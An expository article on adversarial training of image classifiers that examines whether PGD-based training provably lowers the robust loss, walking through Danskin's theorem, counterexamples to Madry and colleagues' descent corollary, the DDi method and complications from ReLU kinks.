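# Danskin's theorem and whether projected-gradient adversarial training lowers the robust loss

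## Adversarial training as a minimization over a maximization

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier hard to fool. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into classes. The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. In adversarial training, before each adjustment, an attack searches for a small change to each example that raises the loss, and the network trains on the changed examples.

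The extra stage is there because accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to accuracy on inputs that somebody has tampered with. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a logistic-regression classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and moving each pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction raised the error rate to 99%. They attributed the failure to many small changes adding up. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, so if an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $m$, a change of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, with signs chosen to match the weights, shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. For a 28 by 28 digit image, which has 784 pixels, a change of 0.25 per pixel shifts the sum by 196 times the average weight size.

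Researchers call an input changed in this way an adversarial example. Using one against a trained model is called evasion, as distinct from poisoning, which corrupts the training data. Spam filters and malware detectors are natural targets. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) showed that the attacker does not need digital access to the input. A large fraction of the altered images still fooled the classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone.

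### The min-max problem

The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes an attacker may make. Usually these are all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) per coordinate, which for an image means per pixel and colour channel. Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the radius and the way size is measured are both part of what "robust" means, and a classifier that withstands one perturbation set may fail on another. Epsilon also has to be small enough that the correct label does not change. With pixels between 0 and 1, an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the images apart.

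Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of training as a single optimization problem. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. For one example, the highest loss an attacker can reach is

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

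and training should find the weights that minimize its average over the data:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The average being minimized is the robust loss. The inner maximization is the search for the worst $\delta$ with the weights held fixed, and a $\delta$ that attains the maximum is an inner maximizer. The outer step updates the weights. Mądry and colleagues trace the history of such problems in statistics and robust optimization back to Abraham Wald's work of the 1930s and 1940s.

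The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses a perturbation for each input after seeing the weights. A low robust loss therefore guarantees a low loss against any attacker confined to $\mathcal{S}$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If $\phi(\theta)$ is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for an example, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no such attacker can change the model's answer on that example.

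### FGSM and PGD

For a neural network nobody has a formula for the inner maximum, and in practice an attack looks for a high loss by following gradients. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each coordinate of the input increases. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss by its straight-line approximation around $x$. Under that approximation the worst change moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

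$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For logistic regression FGSM finds the true maximum. A deep network bends, though, and the gradient at $x$ can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the perturbation set. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and clipping any pixel that had strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Projected gradient descent, PGD, as Mądry and colleagues used it, is the same procedure from a random starting point inside the set:

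$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns a point to the nearest allowed one. When the limit applies per coordinate, projecting just means clipping each coordinate. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs: it descends on minus the loss.)

A two-coordinate example shows one full step. Suppose a two-class classifier computes the score $z = 2 - 3x_1 + x_2$ and gives the correct class the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The clean input is $x = (0.50, 0.20)$, where $z = 0.70$ and the loss is 0.403. With $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the attacker may use any point with $x_1$ between 0.40 and 0.60 and $x_2$ between 0.10 and 0.30. The random start is $x^0 = (0.58, 0.15)$, where the loss is 0.509, and the step size is 0.04.

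The gradient at $x^0$ is $(1.20, -0.40)$. PGD uses only the signs, so the step adds 0.04 to the first coordinate and subtracts 0.04 from the second, giving $(0.62, 0.11)$. The first coordinate is now outside the box, so clipping returns it to 0.60. This gives $x^1 = (0.60, 0.11)$, with loss 0.550. One more step reaches the corner $(0.60, 0.10)$, where the loss is 0.554. Because the score is linear, this corner is the true maximum. Since 0.554 is below 0.693, no allowed change can make this classifier mislabel this input. Stopping after one step would have slightly underestimated the maximum loss, at 0.550. On a deep network the shortfall could be much larger, since the loss may have several local maxima and PGD climbs toward whichever one its starting point leads to.

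### The training loop

Training on attacked inputs is older than PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized the average of the loss on clean examples and the loss on FGSM examples, recomputing the FGSM examples as the weights changed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut one network's error rate against FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked inputs and replaced FGSM with PGD, a stronger attack. For each example in a small batch, their method picks a random point in the perturbation set and runs PGD from there with the weights frozen. It then averages the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over the attacked inputs and uses that average to take an ordinary training step.

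"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" set epsilon to 0.3 on MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, and ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it set epsilon to 8 and ran 7 steps of size 2, with pixels between 0 and 255. It ran PGD only once each time an example came up, on the grounds that the example would get a new random start the next time. Each PGD step takes one backward pass through the network, so an update takes 8 passes on CIFAR-10 and 41 on MNIST, compared with one in ordinary training. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the clean image but not to cross its full width of 0.6 from a random start near the opposite edge.

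One detail of the outer step carries most of the theoretical weight. The perturbation $\hat\delta$ that the attack returns depends on the weights, because different weights would have led PGD somewhere else. The full derivative of the loss at the attacked input therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L\big(\theta, x+\hat\delta(\theta), y\big) = \nabla_\theta L + \Big(\frac{d\hat\delta}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_x L.$$

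Adversarial training treats the attack as a fixed change to the data when computing the weight gradient, ignoring how the attack depends on the weights. FGSM leaves little choice. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight update cannot account for how the attack will change. For PGD the omission is deliberate. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, includes code that detaches the perturbation before computing the weight gradient. Mądry and colleagues justified this step with Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum that assumes the search has found an exact maximizer.

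*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the most widely used way to make models robust, and it states the same min-max problem, with FGSM or PGD used for the inner maximization. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, extend adversarial training with synthetic training images or with a penalty when predictions on clean and attacked inputs differ.

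### Attack loss and robust loss

During training Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss on the PGD examples and saw it fall steadily. They read the curve as a sign that they were solving the min-max problem. The inference has a hole in it, and the hole is easy to state. The attack loss is the loss at the inputs that a particular attack actually finds. The perturbation $\hat\delta$ is only one of the candidates over which the maximum ranges, so for every example

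$$L(\theta, x+\hat\delta, y) \;\le\; \phi(\theta).$$

The attack loss is a lower bound on the robust loss. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the difference between the two the model's obscurity to the attack. Any change in the robust loss during training is therefore the change in the attack loss plus the change in obscurity, but the training curve records only the attack loss.

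The attack loss can fall while the robust loss rises. Suppose that for one input the loss has two peaks inside the perturbation set, one of height 1.2, which PGD reaches, and one of height 2.0, which it misses. An update against the first peak lowers it to 0.9, but because the same weights also shape the second peak, the update happens to raise that one to 2.3. The attack loss has fallen by 0.3, and the robust loss has risen by 0.3. Nothing in the training objective discourages this, because an update that makes PGD miss a high-loss input lowers the attack loss just as well as one that corrects the network's output there.

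Uesato and colleagues found that the loss an attack finds can be far below the true maximum. They attacked several published defences with a method that estimates gradients from random finite changes to the input, so it still works where the network's own gradients are useless. One ImageNet defence, which placed a denoising step in front of the classifier, fell from 75% accuracy in its original evaluation to 0% against the new attack. A CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% to under 10%. Neither defence used PGD training, so these results show that a low attack loss can be almost no evidence of robustness, but not how large the gap is for PGD-trained networks.

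Mądry and colleagues had better evidence than the falling loss curve. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This bears directly on the gap between the loss PGD finds and the true maximum, because the restarts should have found a much higher peak if it had a wide basin. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could still exist where gradient methods rarely land.

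The robust loss can also be bounded from above. A verifier is a program that proves that no allowed perturbation changes a network's answer, or finds one that does. Faster, incomplete verifiers can give an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) calls the "verified loss". If this bound is small, the true loss must be small too, which an attack can never show. But the bounds are often loose, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that the best networks with provable robustness still have a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than adversarially trained ones. Computing the worst-case loss exactly is as hard as verification, so for a large network the robust loss can usually only be placed between an underestimate from attacks and a large overestimate from incomplete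 verifiers.

### Three separate questions

"Does adversarial training work?" runs together three things that can come apart.

Comparing PGD's result with that of an exact solver or a stronger attack on the same network, with its weights fixed, is enough to test whether PGD finds the maximum. This requires no training.

A training step that uses the gradient at the perturbation found by the inner search may fail to lower the robust loss even when the search is perfect, because an input may have several equally bad perturbations and an update against one may raise the loss at another. When the search falls a little short of the maximum, the gradient may still point in the right direction. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* offers a rule of thumb from practice that training goes better when the inner search is better, and adds that it is very hard to prove anything about the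 gradient when the search is inexact.

Lowering the robust loss does not guarantee that a model resists attack. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse to predicting the same class for every input. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth on every input has a robust loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so training may lower the robust loss to 2.30 from a higher value and still produce a useless classifier. Working models with about the same robust loss can also differ in accuracy under attack. With two classes, for example, one model might give the correct class probability 0.51 on every attacked input, while another gives it 0.58 on half of them and 0.45 on the rest. Both have a mean loss of about 0.67, but the first classifies every attacked input correctly and the second only half of them.

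Testing with the training attack is a weak check on whether training lowered the robust loss, because a network easily learns to do well on the kind of input it trained on. The tutorial chapter trains a small MNIST network at epsilon 0.1 and reduces its error under PGD from 71% to 2.8%. The error is 2.6% under FGSM and 2.9% under PGD with twice as many steps, or 2.8% from random starts. The similar error rates are somewhat reassuring, but all of these attacks follow the sign of the same gradient, so if training had made that gradient misleading for one attack, it would probably mislead the others too.

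## What Danskin's theorem proves, and where the usual corollary fails

Danskin's theorem is correct, and it supports the outer step when an input has only one worst perturbation. If PGD finds that perturbation, a small enough step lowers the robust loss. When several perturbations tie for the worst, the step can raise the robust loss no matter how small it is.

### The theorem

John Danskin published the theorem in a 1966 paper and again in a 1967 monograph on max-min problems and weapons allocation. In these problems, one side allocates its weapons and the other responds after seeing the allocation, so the first side must judge each allocation by the worst response to it. Adversarial training has the same order of moves, with the network's weights in place of the allocation.

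For a single example, write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for $L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$, so that $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} g(\theta,\delta)$. The theorem gives the slope of $\phi$ as the weights leave $\theta$ in a direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\lim_{t\downarrow 0}\frac{\phi(\theta+th)-\phi(\theta)}{t}.$$

This slope is the directional derivative. The limit uses only positive values of $t$, so the slopes along $h$ and $-h$ are separate quantities. For a smooth function, one is always minus the other. This can fail at a kink. For example, $|x|$ rises at rate 1 in both directions from zero.

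Danskin's assumptions are mild. The perturbation set has to be compact, which in finitely many dimensions means that it is bounded and contains its boundary. The usual box of changes up to $\varepsilon$ per coordinate qualifies. The function $g$ has to be continuous and, for every $\delta$, differentiable in $\theta$, with a gradient that varies continuously as $\theta$ and $\delta$ change together. The version of the theorem in the appendix of Mądry and colleagues omits the continuity of $g$, without which the maximum may not exist. Cevher's 2023 EPFL lecture, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, includes it. The loss does not have to be convex in the weights or concave in the perturbation, which is why the theorem looked suitable for neural networks.

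Under these assumptions $\phi$ has a slope in every direction, and

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)} h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\mathcal S^*(\theta)$ contains every inner maximizer at $\theta$. To find the slope along $h$, take the weight gradient at each maximizer, compute its inner product with $h$, and keep the largest result.

The proof bounds the slope of $\phi$ in the direction $h$ from below and above. Let $\delta^*$ be any maximizer at $\theta$. The perturbation $\delta^*$ is still allowed at the weights $\theta+th$, so $\phi(\theta+th)\ge g(\theta+th,\delta^*)$, while $\phi(\theta)=g(\theta,\delta^*)$. Subtracting the equality from the inequality, dividing by $t>0$ and letting $t\to0$ shows that the slope is at least $h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. This holds for every maximizer, so the slope is at least the largest value of $h^\top\nabla_\theta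 g(\theta,\delta^*)$ over all maximizers.

For the upper bound, let $\delta_t$ be a maximizer at $\theta+th$. Since $\phi(\theta)\ge g(\theta,\delta_t)$, the rise in $\phi$ is at most $g(\theta+th,\delta_t)-g(\theta,\delta_t)$. By the mean value theorem, this difference is $t$ times the slope of $g(\cdot,\delta_t)$ along $h$ at some point between $\theta$ and $\theta+th$. Because the set is compact, some sequence of the $\delta_t$ converges to a point $\delta_0$ in the set as $t$ shrinks to 0, and because $g$ is continuous, $\delta_0$ is a maximizer at $\theta$. Since the gradient is also continuous, the slopes along this sequence converge to $h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta_0)$, which is at most the maximum of $h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)$ over all maximizers $\delta$ at $\theta$, so the upper bound matches the lower bound.

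If there is only one maximizer $\delta^*$, the formula reduces to $h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$, which is linear in $h$, so $\phi$ is differentiable with gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)$. The gradient is therefore correct even when training holds the attack fixed as the weights change. In the previous section's two-coordinate classifier, the score was $2-3x_1+x_2$ and the worst allowed input was the corner $(0.60, 0.10)$, with loss 0.554. The gradient at that fixed corner predicts that raising the weight on $x_1$ from $-3$ to $-2.9$ lowers the loss by 0.0255. The true worst-case loss falls by 0.0251, and the difference comes from the curvature of the loss.

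### The convex version

A second version of the theorem, associated with the optimization theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, adds the assumption that $g$ is convex in $\theta$ for every $\delta$. Then $\phi$ is convex too, and the gradient at any maximizer, tied or not, is a subgradient of $\phi$. A subgradient at $\theta$ is a vector $v$ for which the straight-line extrapolation never overshoots the function:

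$$\phi(\theta')\ge\phi(\theta)+v^\top(\theta'-\theta)\quad\text{for every }\theta'.$$

The proof takes one line. If $\delta^*$ is a maximizer at $\theta$, then $\phi(\theta')\ge g(\theta',\delta^*)\ge g(\theta,\delta^*)+\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta^*)^\top(\theta'-\theta)$, where $g(\theta,\delta^*)=\phi(\theta)$. The subgradients are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximizers (their convex hull).

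Logistic regression satisfies the convexity assumption, but a network with hidden layers does not, and Cevher notes that the adversarial problem is in general not convex in the weights. Even where the assumption holds, the negative of a subgradient need not be a descent direction. The subgradient inequality bounds $\phi$ from below where $v^\top(\theta'-\theta)$ is positive, but it gives no upper bound on $\phi$ anywhere.

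### Corollary A.2

In the main text, Mądry and colleagues wrote that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradients at inner maximizers correspond to descent directions for the min-max problem. Corollary A.2 in their appendix makes this precise. If $\bar\delta$ is a maximizer and $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\bar\delta,y)$ is nonzero, then $-\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\bar\delta,y)$ is a descent direction for $\phi$. The corollary does not require $\bar\delta$ to be the only maximizer.

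Their proof sets $h=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\bar\delta,y)$ and applies Danskin's formula:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\sup_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\ge\;h^\top h=\|h\|_2^2>0.$$

The inequality is right, because $\bar\delta$ is one of the maximizers in the supremum. But it is about the wrong direction. It establishes that $\phi$ rises along $h$, and the corollary needs $\phi$ to fall along $-h$. For a differentiable function one follows from the other. For a maximum with ties it does not, and the slope along $-h$ has to be worked out separately:

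$$\phi'(\theta;-h)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)}\big(-h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta)\big)=-\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)}h^\top\nabla_\theta g(\theta,\delta).$$

A small step against $h$ lowers the robust loss exactly when $h$ has a positive inner product with the gradient at *every* maximizer. If the inner product is negative at even one maximizer, a small step raises the loss.

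The same argument does work when the inner problem is a minimum, as in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), a paper on adversarial inputs and poisoned models. Danskin's formula then gives the directional derivative as the smallest inner product between the direction and the gradients at the minimizers. If $h$ is the nonzero gradient at one minimizer, the smallest inner product along $-h$ is at most $-\|h\|_2^2$, so $-h$ is a descent direction however many minimizers there are. With an inner maximum, a step against the gradient at one maximizer can leave the loss at the others unchanged or raise it, so the maximum may not fall.

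The condition on ties was easy to overlook. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states Danskin's theorem as the rule that the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the optimum, and then computes the gradient through a single solution for each example. It warns that the theorem "does not strictly apply" because PGD solves the inner problem inexactly. That is a separate difficulty from ties, and it needs its own proofs.

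### Two counterexamples

Cevher's lecture marks the corollary "proven wrong!" and gives a counterexample. Let the weight be a single number $x$, let $\delta$ range over $[-1,1]$, and let the loss be $x\delta$. The maximum over $\delta$ is $|x|$. At $x=0$ the loss is zero for every $\delta$, so every $\delta$ in the interval is a maximizer. At the maximizer $\delta=1$, the gradient with respect to $x$ is 1. Since this gradient is nonzero, moving $x$ downward from 0 should lower $|x|$ according to the corollary, but it raises $|x|$.

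A defender of the corollary could reply that $x=0$ is already the minimum of $|x|$, so no method could have descended from there, and the harm is limited to a little jitter around a solution. A second weight removes this excuse. Take

$$g(\theta,\delta)=\theta_1+2\delta\theta_2,\qquad \delta\in[-1,1],\qquad \phi(\theta)=\theta_1+2|\theta_2|.$$

At the origin $\phi$ is 0, and lowering $\theta_1$ alone would reduce it without limit. Every $\delta$ is again a maximizer, with gradient $(1,2\delta)$. Suppose the search returns $\delta=1$, whose gradient is $(1,2)$. A step of size 0.1 against this gradient moves the weights to $(-0.1,-0.2)$, where $\phi=-0.1+0.4=0.3$, so the robust loss has risen from 0 to 0.3. The loss at $\delta=1$ has dropped to $-0.5$, so a training curve that tracked only that perturbation would show the loss falling. A smaller step also raises the robust loss, because for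 any step size $\eta>0$ the new value is $-\eta+4\eta=3\eta$.

This agrees with the inner-product test. The gradient at $\delta=-1$ is $(1,-2)$, and its inner product with $(1,2)$ is $1-4=-3$, so $\phi$ rises at rate 3 along $-(1,2)$.

We can still find a descent direction from Danskin's formula. The gradients $(1,2\delta)$ fill the segment from $(1,-2)$ to $(1,2)$, which is its own convex hull. Its shortest vector is $(1,0)$, and a step of 0.1 in the opposite direction reaches $(-0.1,0)$, where $\phi=-0.1$.

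Unless it is zero, the shortest vector $v^*$ in the hull passes the inner-product test against all the maximizers at once. Every vector $v$ in the hull satisfies $v^\top v^*\ge\|v^*\|^2$, because otherwise moving a little from $v^*$ toward $v$ would produce a shorter vector. No unit direction descends faster than $-v^*/\|v^*\|$, because the slope along any unit vector $h$ is at least $h^\top v^*$, which is at least $-\|v^*\|$, the slope along $-v^*/\|v^*\|$. If the shortest vector is zero, as it is for $|x|$ at 0, $\phi$ does not have a negative slope in any direction.

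The random start makes little difference in this example. At the origin the loss does not depend on $\delta$, so PGD returns its starting point. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the robust loss $\phi$ by $\eta(4|\delta|-1)$. If $\delta$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, the robust loss rises with probability $3/4$.

A gradient step can raise the loss even when there is no tie between maximizers. At $\theta=(0,0.05)$, where $\phi=0.1$, the only maximizer is $\delta=1$. The gradient $(1,2)$ is therefore the true gradient of $\phi$, and the corollary is correct that a small enough step lowers $\phi$. But a step size of 0.1 leads to $(-0.1,-0.15)$, where $\phi=-0.1+0.3=0.2$, because the step crosses the kink at $\theta_2=0$ and $\phi$ increases along the rest of it. Only step sizes below about 0.067 lower the loss.

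### Danskin's Descent Direction

The refutation comes from Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They gave a counterexample to the corollary and stressed that the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss whatever the learning rate. They also proposed a replacement for the outer step, Danskin's Descent Direction or DDi, which looks for the shortest vector in the hull of the gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out the procedure for a batch of $K$ examples:

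1. Run PGD $M$ times on each example from different starting points, giving $M$ candidate perturbations per example.
2. For each $m$ from 1 to $M$, average the weight gradient over the batch, using the $m$-th candidate of every example. Put the $M$ averaged gradients side by side as the columns of a matrix $G$.
3. Find weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$, none negative and summing to 1, that make $\|G\alpha\|_2^2$ as small as possible.
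4. Divide $G\alpha$ by its length and step the other way.

When all $M$ columns are equal, DDi reduces to ordinary PGD training with a normalized step. When they conflict, the minimization cancels the parts on which they disagree. In the example above, PGD run at the origin from ten random starts would return ten different values of $\delta$. With probability 99.8%, these values do not all have the same sign, and the mixture then reaches $(1,0)$.

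The guarantee can fail if the $M$ runs miss a tied maximizer, because the step can then raise the loss there. Pairing the candidates by run number also causes a problem, because it uses only $M$ of the $M^K$ possible combinations across the batch. Suppose two examples each have two tied perturbations with gradients $(1,4)$ and $(1,-2)$. On the first run PGD finds $(1,4)$ for one example and $(1,-2)$ for the other, and on the second run the reverse. Both averaged columns are then $(1,1)$, so DDi steps against $(1,1)$. This raises the robust loss of both examples, because $(1,-2)$ has a negative inner product with $(1,1)$. Stepping against $(1,0)$ would have lowered both losses, and $(1,0)$ is in the full hull but not in the part that DDi searched. The doctoral thesis *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Latorre Gomez, 2023), which includes this work, describes the method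 as the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. That description is accurate when the candidates represent all the maximizers of the batch loss, which PGD cannot ensure.

DDi also needs much more computation than ordinary PGD training. With $M$ candidates, each update takes $M$ times as many backward passes, plus the small minimization over $\alpha$. For $M=10$ and the 7-step CIFAR-10 attack, that is 80 passes instead of 8.

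Latorre and colleagues tested DDi on a synthetic problem and on CIFAR-10. The synthetic problem has two weights, so Cevher's lecture can show the paths of DDi and PGD training on a contour map, along with their robust loss over 50 iterations. DDi found better directions than the PGD gradient did. For CIFAR-10, the lecture plots the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Latorre and colleagues reported that robustness rose faster under DDi early in training and that training was more stable.

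Latorre and colleagues report in their accepted manuscript, but not in the abstract in the conference proceedings, that the CIFAR-10 gain came in networks with smooth activations and without BatchNorm. An activation is the nonlinear function that a network applies to each intermediate value. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. BatchNorm rescales the intermediate values using their mean and variance over the current batch. In networks with both ReLU and BatchNorm, PGD training still did better than DDi, and Latorre and colleagues wrote that "current theory is unable to explain this".

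That result is weak evidence that the false corollary does little damage. Networks with ReLU and BatchNorm are standard in image classification, and if tied maximizers seriously hindered their training, a method that handles ties better should have helped. The evidence is weak because DDi may work badly on such networks. BatchNorm makes the loss on one image depend on the perturbations of the other images in the batch, so the worst case no longer splits into a separate maximum for each example. DDi also normalizes its step, so a comparison with plain PGD training changes both the direction and the step length unless the baseline is normalized too. The normalization can matter a good deal, since *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports that it produced extremely overconfident text classifiers.

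Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, concludes in the lecture that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter". Two arguments could explain why, one about how often ties occur and one about what happens when they do.

### How rare ties are

For a smooth network, exact ties between maximizers with conflicting gradients occur only on a set of weights with zero volume. Danskin's theorem implies that $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable except on a set of zero volume. Wherever $\phi$ is differentiable, all the maximizers must have the same weight gradient, since otherwise its slopes along some $h$ and $-h$ would not cancel. So if the search is exact and the network is smooth, Corollary A.2 is true at almost every setting of the weights.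 In the second counterexample, weights drawn at random land on the line $\theta_2=0$ with probability zero.

But training does not draw weights at random or take infinitely small steps. In that example, a step of size $\eta$ raises the robust loss from any starting point with $|\theta_2|<0.75\eta$, a band around the line of exact ties whose width is proportional to the step size. Minimizing a maximum also tends to move the weights toward ties, because each step lowers the highest peak of the loss over perturbations until it is level with the next one. The two peaks then alternate as the highest.

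The restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran on trained networks are consistent with many near-ties. The final losses for a given image clustered tightly, but the perturbations that produced them were about as far apart as two random points in the perturbation set and nearly perpendicular to each other. The loss also dipped in the middle of the line between two of them. So a trained network usually has many separate, nearly equal peaks in the loss around an image. This does not settle whether an update against one peak raises the loss at another, because that depends on the angles between the *weight* gradients, not the angles between the perturbations. Two quite different perturbations of the same cat photograph may well call for similar changes to the weights, since both have lowered the probability of "cat". In that case the weight gradients have a positive inner product, and an update against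 either perturbation helps with both.

### Progress without descent at every step

Optimization theory has long had methods that converge although individual steps go uphill, and the subgradient method is the standard one. For a convex $\phi$, suppose $v$ is a subgradient at $\theta$ and $\theta^\circ$ is any point with a lower loss. After a step of size $\eta$ against $v$,

$$\|\theta-\eta v-\theta^\circ\|^2=\|\theta-\theta^\circ\|^2-2\eta\,v^\top(\theta-\theta^\circ)+\eta^2\|v\|^2.$$

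The subgradient inequality gives $v^\top(\theta-\theta^\circ)\ge\phi(\theta)-\phi(\theta^\circ)>0$, so for small $\eta$ the step moves the weights closer to $\theta^\circ$, even if it raises the loss. In the second counterexample, let $\theta^\circ=(-1,0)$, where $\phi=-1$. The step from the origin to $(-0.1,-0.2)$ raised $\phi$ to 0.3 but reduced the distance to $\theta^\circ$ from 1 to 0.92.

The effect becomes visible after a few more steps of the example. At $(-0.1,-0.2)$ the only maximizer is $\delta=-1$, with gradient $(1,-2)$, so the next step of 0.1 takes the weights to $(-0.2,0)$. The table continues this path, assuming the search returns $\delta=1$ whenever there is a tie, and compares it with steps against the shortest vector.

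| Steps taken | $\phi$, one maximizer's gradient | $\phi$, shortest vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The path that uses a single maximizer zigzags across the kink and makes the same progress over every two steps. The height of the bumps is proportional to the step size, so they shrink as the learning rate decreases. In this example, the direction that takes more computation gives a smoother curve but little other benefit.

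*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) justifies the outer step in this way, using the gradient at the worst perturbation as a subgradient in a stochastic gradient method without claiming that each step lowers the loss. Neural networks are not convex in their weights, so the distance argument does not carry over directly. *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2018) proves a substitute. Tame functions are, roughly, those whose graphs split into smooth pieces that fit together in an orderly way. They include the losses of practically all networks in use, and the maximum of a tame function over a box is also tame. Every point at which the method settles is a critical point if the step sizes shrink toward zero slowly enough, if the weights stay bounded, and if the random errors average out. For a smooth network's robust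 loss, that means a point where some weighted average of the maximizers' gradients is zero.

This is the best defence of adversarial training against the DDi paper, but it drops the claim of descent. It covers only the long run under a shrinking learning rate, whereas in practice training runs for a fixed number of epochs and lowers the learning rate a few times. A critical point may also have a high robust loss. For example, a network that gives every class the same probability on every input can be a critical point. The theorem also needs subgradients of $\phi$ itself. A gradient at an exact maximizer is a subgradient of $\phi$ when the network is smooth, but may not be when it has ReLUs.

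### What ReLU units change

Danskin's theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable in the weights at every allowed perturbation. A ReLU network violates this assumption wherever the input to some unit is exactly zero. Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, also violates it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged the problem but set it aside, arguing that such points form a set of measure zero, so training will never encounter them.

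That reasoning holds for an input chosen without regard to the kinks, but an inner maximizer is often at a kink, as the highest point of a roof is on its ridge. Within any region of input space where no ReLU switches on or off, the network's outputs are linear in the input, so the cross-entropy loss is convex. A convex function on a region with flat sides reaches its maximum at a corner. In $n$ dimensions, each corner lies on at least $n$ independent boundaries, and each boundary is either a limit on one pixel or the kink of a ReLU. Some worst perturbation is therefore always at such a corner, and it lies on at least one kink unless every pixel has moved as far as the limits allow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and if a worst perturbation at a corner leaves ten of them short of their limits, it lies on at least ten kinks.

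A gradient taken at a kink can be badly wrong. Let the weight $\theta$ and the perturbation $\delta$ be single numbers, with $\delta$ in $[-1,1]$, and let

$$g(\theta,\delta)=\theta+3(\delta-\theta)-6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta-\theta).$$

As $\delta$ grows, the loss rises with slope 3 until $\delta=\theta$ and then falls with slope $-3$. For $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, the only maximizer is $\delta=\theta$, so the robust loss is $\phi(\theta)=\theta$, a straight line with slope 1. But at the maximizer the ReLU is at its kink, where deep learning software conventionally gives it a slope of 0, so the computed gradient is $1-3=-2$. Starting from $\theta=0$, a gradient descent step with step size 0.1 raises both $\theta$ and the robust loss to 0.2. The convergence theorem for tame functions does not cover this step, because the only subgradient of $\phi$ is 1.

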